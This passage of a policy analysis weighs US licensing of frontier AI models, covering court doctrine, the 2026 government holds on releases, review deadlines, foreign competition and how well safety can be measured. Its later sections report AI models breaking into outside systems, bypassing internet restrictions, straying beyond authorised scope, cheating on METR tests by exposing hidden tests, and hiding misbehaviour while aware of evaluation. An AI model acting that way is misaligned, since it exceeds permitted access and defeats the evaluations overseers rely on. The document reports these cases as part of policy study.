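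The instruction to interpret the bill broadly may have little effect. Less than three months after the Center for AI Policy published the bill, the Supreme Court ruled in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) that courts should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, although the Court accepted that Congress can expressly leave some decisions to an agency. In FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025), the Court confirmed that Congress may delegate broad power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

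A narrow licensing bill should pass these tests fairly comfortably because it states the agency's main power explicitly. If the statute says that nobody may deploy a model costing over $1 billion without a permit, the agency doesn't have to infer that power from vague language. The uncertainty is about restrictions the agency might add later. If it used its general authority to ban all training above 10^26 FLOP, a court would have to decide whether one sentence about "any and all" methods was clear enough to authorize the ban, and none of these cases settles that question.

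The doctrine is a bigger threat to a government that controls AI without a new law, because it has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* that a robust licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, but that the government might achieve some of the same goals with export controls, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act. Two years later, the Trump administration used export controls to take two AI models away from the public.

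### The holds of June and July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. On 5 May CAISI, the government's testing body, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would give it access to unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements, so every major American developer was then taking part in voluntary testing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

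President Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note to clients, attributes the rejection to reported concerns from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Trump privately signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) and several law firms confirm that the order dates from 2 June. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, dates it to 1 June, and VKTR (2026) illustrates its report with a photograph of Trump signing executive orders on 3 June. If the signing was private, as BGR reported, the photograph probably shows other orders.

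The executive order told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to frontier models before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to allow for up to 30 days of government access and to prepare for classified tests. The order also stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

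Ten days later, on 12 June, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access. Export controls restrict what goes to foreigners, not what Americans may use at home, so presumably Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it couldn't separate its foreign users from the rest quickly enough. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, so it ended around 1 July.

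OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June. Instead it offered a preview to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was limiting the release at the government's request, and Altman called the change "Bad news" on social media. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had told OpenAI it could launch the model broadly.

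| | Mythos and Fable | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| How the government acted | Export controls | A request |
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| What the public lost | All access | Access at launch, except for selected partners |
| Length | 19 days | 12 days until the reported clearance; Tech Policy Press counts two weeks |

The administration's stated concern in the order was cybersecurity, and Mythos gave it good reason to worry. Much less has been said publicly to justify the individual holds. OpenAI and Altman reported the government's request without explaining it. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* quotes a statement of 3 August that the federal government "cannot be passive as these capabilities emerge". The statement came after both holds had ended and cited an incident from that summer, so it can hardly explain either decision.

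The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. It appears to apply to proprietary models with the most advanced cyber abilities and exclude open models, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The 2024 model bill would have been hardest on open-weight developers, whereas the framework apparently doesn't cover them. Outsiders can't judge whether this exclusion is justified while the text is secret.

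### Whether this was licensing in fact

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often criticizes Trump. Conner concedes that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he argues that the government now decides which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it.

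GPT-5.6 is his best example. OpenAI had finished the model and wanted to release it, but the government asked the company to hold back, and OpenAI released it widely only after the government agreed. The dates strengthen the argument. When OpenAI accepted the request on 26 June, Anthropic's models had been offline for fourteen days and would stay offline for about five more, so OpenAI already knew what the government could do to a company that displeased it.

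Conner also writes of an administration "punishing companies for not complying with its requests", but he doesn't identify any request about releasing Mythos or Fable that Anthropic had refused, and the voluntary framework didn't exist yet on 12 June. He does describe a long dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which had tried to designate the company a supply-chain risk. That makes retaliation plausible, but Mythos's hacking abilities would explain the controls just as well.

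He calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the executive order. That seems fair politically but not legally, because the order's disclaimer limits only what "this section" of the order authorises, and Commerce already had its export powers. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* described the order as disclaiming any authority to create licensing requirements, which is more reassuring than the order's actual wording.

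Neither hold quite fits the definition of licensing. The Anthropic order was closer to a stop order because the models were already in use, although export controls typically forbid a transfer until the government grants a licence. No known rule barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6, so it could have refused the request and taken the consequences. But a company that expects severe consequences will wait just as it would under a statute, so Conner is right about what happened to GPT-5.6. Two holds in one summer are not much evidence of a settled system for every frontier model.

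The Supreme Court has dealt with official pressure of this kind before. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent distributors lists of books it found objectionable, with reminders that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Court treated its notices as an unlawful prior restraint. In NRA v. Vullo (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress somebody's speech. OpenAI might have had a claim under these cases if a model is speech and the request carried a threat, but a company in a hurry to launch has little reason to test either point in court.

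### What published criteria, deadlines, reasons and courts would fix

Conner imagines the government secretly naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to a model before an election, while refusing the Democrats. Published criteria would make this much harder, because the Democrats could show that they met the same conditions. Conner also fears that a government might demand political changes to a model's answers before allowing its release. Criteria should therefore also state what officials may not consider. S. 5616 would rule out such demands, since its only grounds for prohibition are weapons and cyber risks.

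Publishing the tests would let developers train their models to pass them and might help attackers. Congress could instead require the agency to publish what it measures and what result is acceptable, and keep only the test questions secret. A judge with security clearance could then check whether officials had marked one company's model more harshly than another's.

Deadlines stop officials from blocking a project by ignoring it. The 30 days of access in the executive order would be a reasonable limit for many models, and approval could follow automatically unless the agency objected. Automatic approval is risky if the agency is overwhelmed, so the law could let the agency ask a court for more time but require it to show why the model might be dangerous. This would borrow from the procedure Freedman required for films.

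Requiring an agency to give written reasons does little to limit its discretion unless a judge can compare those reasons with a published standard. In Lakewood v. Plain Dealer (1988), an Ohio city's mayor had to give reasons for refusing a permit for newspaper racks on the street. The Supreme Court struck down the ordinance because nothing in it prevented him from just writing that a rack was not in the public interest. An agency that could refuse a model as "insufficiently safe" would have the same freedom.

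Court review has to be fast, because a company that releases a new model every four months will have replaced the disputed model before a six-month case ends. A law could require a ruling within two weeks, though judges would still tend to defer to officials on national security. Even so, companies would have more recourse than they do under export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of Commerce's decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge a federal agency, which leaves them mainly with constitutional claims.

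Even with these safeguards, a frontier developer will be under pressure not to challenge the agency, because it will always need another permit soon. If Aldgate sues over a refusal in March, the same agency will review its next application in July, and officials can ask for an extra test without breaking any rule. Aldgate might reasonably accept an unfair condition without complaint. Drug companies and banks face the same problem, and a narrow law may make it worse because the agency would know all its applicants so well.

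The objection to discretion therefore depends mostly on how a bill is drafted. Published standards, a short list of grounds for refusal and quick access to a judge would remove much of the room for abuse, but the 2024 bill doesn't provide enough of any of them. The 2025 bill's independent auditor would at least give a company evidence to show a court if the federal office demanded more.

### Compared with no control, or with informal control

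After June 2026, the alternative to licensing may no longer be a market in which companies release what they like, which is what critics usually compare it with. Under the 2024 bill, a company could hold the agency to a list of considerations, a 60-day target and an appeals process. OpenAI had none of these while it waited for GPT-5.6 to be cleared. Tech Policy Press accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but warns that a process built on White House discretion could become permanent.

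This is a good argument for legislation, but a licensing law wouldn't necessarily be an improvement. A President who signed one would still have export controls. He could approve a model through the licensing agency and block it through Commerce, or threaten to use one process to get his way in the other. To replace informal control, the statute would have to make its procedure the only way to hold back a model on safety grounds. Conner proposes something close to this. He would give the President a temporary power to restrict models and subject every restriction to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, "regardless of the authority used".

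A statute would also give an abusive administration some new advantages. OpenAI could have refused an informal request, but under the 2024 bill, training a model after being denied a license carries at least ten years in prison. The President who informally pressured companies would nominate the head of the agency. Every later President would inherit that power, whereas the informal practice of 2026 might end with the current President.

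A critic who expects the informal controls to fade can reasonably still prefer no law. But a company that expects another call from the White House before its next launch would face less government discretion under a licensing law with narrow grounds and an exclusive procedure.

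## Delay and competition from abroad

Even a fair agency with clear rules needs time to decide, and critics argue that foreign rivals would use that time to catch up. Loesel (2026) recalls in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that President Trump said much the same of a Biden-era rule that only made developers share safety test results. The lawyers Loring, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Oversight by Invitation* that in May 2026 he dropped the first draft of his own executive order because an order of that kind "gets in the way" of leading China. They describe the version he signed in June as sixty days lighter. That version allows up to 30 days of government access before release, so the draft presumably allowed 90.

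The argument about delay and foreign competition assumes that reviews are slow relative to AI development, that agencies miss their deadlines, that every update needs approval, and that foreign companies keep working while American ones wait. Narrowing a bill's scope doesn't make any of these assumptions false, although an agency with few applicants is less likely to miss its deadlines.

### Sixty days and seven weeks

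The 2024 model bill gives a panel 60 days to decide an application, which is longer than most leading models stay in the lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported in mid-2026 that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, but that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and the median leading model has held it for about seven weeks. Globaia, a website that charts the same index, counts only 12 changes from one company to another since March 2023, so in about five of the 17 cases a company seems to have replaced its own model.

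A licensing review need not make a model out of date before release, because the model that replaces it must be reviewed too. Suppose Aldgate finishes a model on 1 March, a rival finishes a better one on 19 April, and Aldgate finishes an even better one on 7 June. Without a licensing law, the first two models each lead for 49 days. If every review takes 60 days, the releases move to 30 April, 18 June and 6 August, and the first two models still lead for 49 days each.

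This works only if the delays are equal. If the agency took 60 days over Aldgate's first model and 10 over its rival's, the rival would release on 29 April, a day before Aldgate, and Aldgate's model would never lead. Companies therefore have more to fear from uneven reviews than from long ones. In its complaint about the government's holds on models that summer, the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release", and a company in that position can't plan a launch.

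A 60-day review also helps rivals that need no permit. If a competitor could match Aldgate's model about 4.4 months later while spending just under the 2025 bill's $1 billion threshold, the review would cut Aldgate's time alone on the market to about 2.4 months.

Even when the delay is equal for all companies, the public gets every model 60 days later, and Aldgate has $1.5 billion tied up in a model it can't yet sell. If that money costs the company 10% a year, each 60-day wait costs about $25 million, slightly more than the $20 million assumed earlier for compliance. This is less than critics usually imply, but narrowing the law to fewer companies wouldn't reduce it.

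R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that found a median of 49 days between frontier releases at a leading lab in 2026. At that pace, a company releases about seven models a year. If each review takes 60 days and the agency reviews models side by side, the company can still release seven a year, each 60 days late. If the agency accepts only one application at a time from each company, it can decide only six of that company's applications a year, and the queue keeps growing.

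The gaps between releases could also shorten. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, identifies automated AI research as the capability most likely to make development outrun "any fixed standards review cycle". It wants companies to report on this automation every quarter and disclose any material change within four business days. If automated research shortened the gap between releases to 25 days, a 60-day review would leave the public two or three versions behind. A review period that Congress considered short could therefore become long relative to the pace of releases.

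### One new model and four updates

Aldgate has been releasing an improved version every four months. Suppose it speeds up and plans one new model and four substantial updates in a year. Under the 2024 bill, it would need four permits for the new model if it also adds to its data centre, and two for each update, one to possess the new weights and one to deploy them. Aldgate would have to file twelve applications that year.

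The table assumes that every full review takes all 60 days. Where reviews run in parallel, Aldgate files its first three applications for the new model together and applies for each update's weights permit while its engineers are preparing the update. The seven-day figure for the fast track is invented, because the bill shortens the form but thezvi's account gives no shorter deadline.

| How the agency handles the applications | New model | Four updates | Total wait |
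|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4 × 60 = 240 days | 8 × 60 = 480 days | 720 days |
| In parallel where possible | 2 × 60 = 120 days | 4 × 60 = 240 days | 360 days |
| In parallel, with two updates on a seven-day fast track | 120 days | 2 × 60 + 2 × 7 = 134 days | 254 days |
| Permit for deploying the new model only | 60 days | None | 60 days |

If the agency reviews the applications one after another, a one-year programme needs two years of reviews on top of the time Aldgate spends training. No frontier company could work like that. The totals for parallel reviews, which look almost as bad, exaggerate the harm because Aldgate's engineers keep working during a review. If they finish a model or update every 73 days and each deployment review takes 60, the company can make all five releases within the year, with the new model on day 60 and its updates on days 133, 206, 279 and 352. But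 for 60 of every 73 days, customers use an older version than the best one Aldgate has finished.

Licensing delays could make the public less safe. Suppose Aldgate discovers that users can trick its model into explaining how to make a toxin, and retrains the model to prevent this. Under the 2024 bill, the retrained model would seem to need at least one new permit. In the meantime, Aldgate would have to keep selling the faulty version or withdraw the product.

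American medical device law offers a way around this. Since 2022, it has let a manufacturer get a plan of future changes approved along with the device, and then make those changes without a new application. An AI permit could likewise allow Aldgate to fix faults, make the model faster and retrain it within stated limits, and require a new review only if tests showed a substantial gain in a dangerous ability. Whether every update needs approval therefore depends on how a bill is drafted, and the 2024 bill is badly drafted in this respect.

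### When the agency misses its deadline

Jules Robins and thezvi broadly supported the 2024 bill, but thezvi disliked how calmly its drafters accepted that the agency might lack the capacity to decide within 60 days. He cited the American immigration system as a warning. He also worried that if one panel asked for revisions and a new, randomly drawn panel reviewed them, the second might object to something the first had accepted. Each extra round could add another 60 days.

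Narrow scope helps limit delay by reducing the number of applications open at once. On average, that number equals the applications filed each year multiplied by the fraction of a year each one takes. If five companies each file twelve applications a year and each application takes 60 days, about ten are open at once (60 × 60 ÷ 365). With panels of three, the agency would need about thirty judges if none sat on two panels at a time. A law covering 500 companies at the same rate would have nearly a thousand applications open at once.

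Even a small staff shortage matters, because the backlog accumulates. If the agency received 60 applications a year but could decide only 50, 20 would be waiting after two years. A new applicant would then wait nearly five months before anybody looked at its file.

Congress can decide in advance what happens if the agency misses the 60-day deadline. The 2024 bill apparently leaves the applicant waiting. Under approval by default, the permit would take effect automatically unless the agency had refused it by then. This makes the agency bear the consequences of a late decision, but a short-staffed agency could end up approving models it hadn't finished testing.

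OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law has a similar rule. CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, pointed out that such a requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The same would be true of a licensing law with approval by default, which a hostile Congress could turn into a registration law just by cutting the agency's budget.

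The United States has tried approval by default with the same 60-day period. Under the drug law of 1938, an application to sell a new medicine took effect on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed or refused it. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, the official in charge, repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60 days. The company withdrew the application in March 1962. Congress changed the law that year to require explicit government approval before a new drug could go on sale.

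Kelsey was right about thalidomide, but any official could evade a deadline by using her method of restarting the clock with requests for missing material. A licensing law should therefore allow the agency only one such request, made within the first week or so, with no restarts after that. S. 5616 has no such limit. It lets the Under Secretary demand whatever additional materials a review requires, and its 90-day clock starts only when the office accepts the developer's notice. The bill requires an annual report on the number and outcomes of reviews, but doesn't require the report to include how long they took.

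### Drug approval before and after user fees

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release AI models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (quoted by the blogger stephenvantran, 2026). Supporters of fast AI licensing should be wary of this comparison, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes far longer than 60 days to review a drug.

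Drug approval used to take even longer. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies for applications and spend the money on reviewers. In return the agency accepted targets, such as acting on 90% of ordinary applications within twelve months. Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office, reported in *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) that the median approval time for ordinary new drug applications fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

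A licensing agency with more money and firm targets can cut its approval time roughly in half. A frontier developer could easily afford the fees. The FDA now charges more than $4 million for an application with clinical data, about 0.3% of what Aldgate spends on training. But even the reduced time of 14 months would be far too slow for AI, since a leading lab releases eight or nine models in that time. Nothing in the history of drug approval shows that an agency can reliably make a difficult safety decision in 60 days.

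Faster reviews may also be worse. The General Accounting Office found that manufacturers withdrew a higher share of drugs for safety reasons after the 1992 law than before it, though the size of the difference depended on which years it compared. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, officials under time pressure approve some drugs they would otherwise have examined further, and AI officials with 60 days would be under much more pressure.

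A more promising precedent is the FDA's programme for reviewing cancer drugs as the data arrive. In 2018 the agency approved a new use for the breast cancer drug ribociclib less than a month after the company applied, because reviewers already knew the drug and had begun studying the results before the application. An AI agency could likewise test partly trained versions of a model and limit the final review to whatever had changed since. The agency would need access to the developer's systems before the model was finished, and some companies might object to that more than to the delay.

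### Training permits, deployment permits and the American lead

How much a licensing delay helps foreign competitors depends on whether it comes before training or before release. While Aldgate waits to deploy a finished model, its researchers can start on the next one. Under S. 5616 they can also use the finished model in that work, because the bill defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. The company loses sales and customer feedback during the wait, but its research need not slow down.

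A permit to train, by contrast, can delay every new generation of models. If Aldgate has the machines and staff ready, a 60-day wait for permission delays the new model by 60 days. If a Chinese rival takes a year to train each generation and Aldgate takes a year plus 60 days, Aldgate would lose a four-month lead after two generations and a seven-month lead after three and a half.

Aldgate could avoid much of this loss by applying while it was building its data centre or finishing the previous model. But the 2024 bill would require it to predict the new model's capabilities in its application. The earlier it applies, the less it knows about those capabilities and the more likely it is to need a revised permit. A permit for a range of sizes and methods would let companies apply earlier, but would give the agency less information.

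The estimates of the American lead come from Epoch AI, which found that the United States has developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January, a slightly larger gap than in October 2025. The table compares these gaps with one 60-day review and with two in a row.

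| Gap on Epoch's index | Length | Share taken up by 60 days | Share taken up by 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | 28% | 56% |
| The same, at its narrowest | 4 months | 49% | 99% |
| The same, at its widest | 14 months | 14% | 28% |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, since January 2026 | About 4 months | 49% | 99% |

The seven-month average compares countries, while the four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the two cover different periods. Companies in either country can release either kind of model. The four-month figure therefore doesn't show that China has narrowed the gap by three months, and the seven-month average may not describe the lead in October 2026.

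The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, which excludes companies' unreleased models. If American developers held every finished model for 60 days, their measured lead over China would shrink by two months even if their research continued at full speed. The shorter lead would matter for sales and for anyone whose defences depend on the newest public model, but less for a government that could use the unreleased model itself.

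A later American release might even slow some Chinese developers down, because they can distil American models only once they have access to them. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the two-month loss this would offset, so it is only a reason to doubt that the full two months would be lost.

Supporters of safety rules also value the lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, recommends extending it to allow more time to manage risks. On this view, a 60-day review is one way to use that time. It could be worthwhile if it finds dangers that the company missed, but not if officials spend most of the 60 days on paperwork.

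The objection about foreign rivals is strongest against laws that require a permit to train a model, and it holds against any such law. It is much weaker against the 2025 bill if that bill requires a permit only for deployment. American companies would still lose some sales to foreign models already on the market, unless those models needed permits too.

### Foreign models sold in the United States

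S. 5616 would cover many foreign developers. It applies to any model above its computing threshold that is "accessible to users in the United States", and its definition of a developer isn't limited to American companies. A Chinese company that wanted to sell such a model to Americans would have to run the same evaluation and send the same notice as Aldgate. The bill would also require sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers, including who really owns them.

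A gap in the congressional bill's definitions could let open-weight models avoid evaluation. In the bill, "deploy" refers only to an action by the model's developer. If a Chinese company published its weights and an American cloud company offered the unmodified model to customers, the cloud company wouldn't be a developer. The duty to evaluate the model would fall on the Chinese company, which might ignore it. Officials could fine that company, but they might have no way to collect the money. Congress could close the gap by applying the same duties to anyone who sells access to a covered model in the United States. Stopping people from downloading the weights would be much harder.

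The same definition helps American companies abroad. If Aldgate trained a model and blocked American users, S. 5616 apparently wouldn't cover it, so Aldgate could sell it in Europe without notifying anybody. Under the 2024 model bill, by contrast, a plan to keep the model out of places without adequate AI safety laws would count in Aldgate's favour when it applied for a deployment permit. A Chinese competitor could serve all the customers in those places, and Aldgate would lose them for as long as the restriction lasted, which could be far longer than 60 days.

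The other bills are less clear. The 2024 bill makes it a crime to use a frontier model without a permit, which might put the burden on a foreign developer's American customers. The Center for AI Policy's announcement of the 2025 bill doesn't mention foreign developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Act* (2026) describes its subject as frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests it was written with imports in mind, but that phrase alone doesn't impose a duty on anyone.

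Chinese companies also face review before release at home. Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register before serving the public. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) presents evaluation before release as a Chinese practice that America has started to copy. The Chinese rules are largely about political content and apply to services for the public inside China, so a company can train a model or publish it abroad without going through them. Still, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier while needing approval for their home market, which is some evidence that review before release doesn't ruin an industry.

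### The companies' own pauses

In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks and applied to work on preparing the company's latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside systems during tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

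In September, OpenAI paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

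These pauses are strong evidence that a frontier company can survive a few weeks' delay. OpenAI's rivals didn't have to stop when it did, and one-sided delays like these should hurt a company most. But the completed pauses with a known length and the government's holds that summer all lasted less than 60 days, so they don't show that a company could tolerate a 60-day delay for every new model and update. It is also too early to tell how much the September pause will harm OpenAI.

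A licensing law makes every covered model wait, including those with nothing wrong with them, on a timetable the company doesn't control. A company that chooses to pause does so because it has found a problem, and it can decide what to stop, move its engineers to other work, and choose when to start again. A licensing delay is therefore harder to plan for, and if the model is harmless, the only benefit is the reassurance of an official check.

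A company has to notice a problem before it pauses, and it can end its own pause as soon as a rival gets ahead. An imposed pause can last until someone outside the company is satisfied, which is the main reason to impose one. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act fall between a company's own pause and a licence. They would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a particular model's development or use, but the Office of Rep. Trahan describes limits of 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill includes another safeguard, compensation for innocent parties when the government intervenes in an emergency. Neither model bill appears to compensate a company for an ordinary review that runs late.

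Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The leaders of OpenAI and xAI made similar calls within days, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. This is a change from 2025, when OpenAI's Sam Altman called heavy-handed prior approval disastrous, but none of these leaders was asking for a licensing law. Slowing down also benefits whichever company is ahead, because equal delays would preserve its lead.

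Amodei would respond to Chinese competition by restricting China's access to advanced chips and American models. He would also seek a deal in which both countries test models before release and limit the use of AI to automate AI research. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the restrictions would give China little reason to accept the deal, because if both countries slowed down equally while America kept its advantage in chips, China would stay in second place for good. The Institute would offer China equal access to chips in exchange for a mutual slowdown, but admits that many Americans would resist this because China might then catch up or take the lead.

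If the two governments agreed to slow down together and could check each other's compliance, foreign rivals would no longer gain from an American review. The United States would also need a legal way to hold its own companies to the agreement, and a permit requirement could provide one.

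## Whether safety can be measured well enough to license

An agency needs a standard for judging applications before it can refuse a licence, and critics doubt that anyone can write one. They argue that no reliable test shows whether a frontier model is safe, that an agency without such a test can only guess, and that standards adopted now will become fixed in law while the science keeps changing. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that people who would regulate only the uses of AI hope to spare developers "thickets of technical standards".

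Narrowing a bill doesn't answer this objection and may strengthen it. An agency that licensed every AI model would mostly review models similar to ones people had used for years, but under a narrow law it would review only the newest and most capable models, which nobody has had time to study.

The agency would have to measure a model's capabilities to decide which duties apply, then judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough. The 2025 model bill largely avoids measuring capabilities by basing duties on spending instead. The 2024 bill requires such measurement, because a score of 80% on one listed benchmark puts a model in the tier that needs permits.

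### Measuring capabilities

In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it put code in its draft submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

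| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The middle range extends to more than five years of full-time work, and METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, partly because there are few long tasks. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. If a law required a licence for any model that completed at least 80% of those five, the threshold would be four tasks, so the decision could depend on whether one answer counted as cheating.

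Whether a test should count cheating by the model as failure or success depends on the danger being measured. Counting it as failure gives a better idea of what the model can do for an honest employer. An agency worried about hacking might prefer to count it as success, because a model that breaks into its own test has shown a skill that hackers could use.

The software around a model can matter just as much. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and a harness is the program that passes them to the model and manages its memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. A rule covering models that score at least 80% would therefore cover Astra only with the second harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness,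 not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with that harness even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

Two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A gain that large would raise a score from 27% to 81% without any more training. Companies like to advertise the higher number, but a company hoping to avoid a licence would report the lower one. A bill could prevent this by counting the best result from any setup that customers can use, although somebody might invent a better setup after the agency had classified the model.

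Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Epoch AI once estimated that about one in 20 problems in FrontierMath, its advanced mathematics benchmark, needed correction. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By June the figure was 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

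If a third of the official answers had been wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored about 67%, too low to trigger an 80% rule. OpenAI also supports the FrontierMath project, which would create a conflict of interest if its legal duties depended on the score.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, found similar faults in February 2026. Of the 138 problems it examined, which models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved 95% of the problems might score only 79% and not be covered by the rule. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would raise their scores.

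Most of these errors make models look less capable than they are, so they should worry supporters of licensing more than companies. None of these tests measures danger directly. A model can excel at mathematics and still be no help to someone making a pathogen. Hacking tests are more relevant, but Irregular's *FrontierCyber* reports that models are saturating many of the established ones. Once every frontier model scores above 80%, the rule can't separate a competent hacker from an exceptional one. Irregular sells security testing, so it has a reason to want new tests, but others can easily check for saturation.

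Benchmarks are better at showing that a model is weak. A sample safety framework from METR for developers behind the frontier treats a model as safe enough to release if, among other conditions, it scores substantially below the leading models of early 2024 on cheap tests. With a margin that wide, the result can hold even if many of the questions are faulty. A bill could use spending to decide who is covered, then exempt models with low scores. For the tiers, then, the objection depends on how the bill is drafted, and it fails against a plain spending threshold.

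### Judging whether safeguards are sufficient

Suppose testers ask Aldgate's model for help with a biological weapon 3,000 times, and it refuses every time. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so Aldgate can only be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 requests. To show a rate below one in a million, it would need three million refusals in a row. Both calculations assume that real users try the same tricks as the testers and that the model behaves the same way outside a test. METR found that Sol had "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about its evaluation.

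The 2024 bill calls for evidence that a model is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions, but a clean test record might not provide it. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since it might have learned to avoid detection. Telling a well-behaved model from one that hides its faults requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which METR says the usual testing before release can't provide.

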